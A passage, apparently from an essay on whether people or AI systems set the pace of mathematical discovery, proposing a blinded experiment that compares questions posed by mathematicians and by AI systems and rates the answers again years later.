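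To test the third position, mathematicians could propose 100 new questions in a field and AI systems another 100. The same model would then work on all 200, with the same amount of computing for each, and specialists who didn't know who had proposed each question would rate the answers. If the answers to the AI systems' questions were rated as highly, choosing questions would no longer be a reason to think that people set the pace of discovery. The specialists would have to rate the answers again after several years, since Euler's contemporaries could hardly have guessed how much mathematics would come from the question about the seven bridges of Königsberg.
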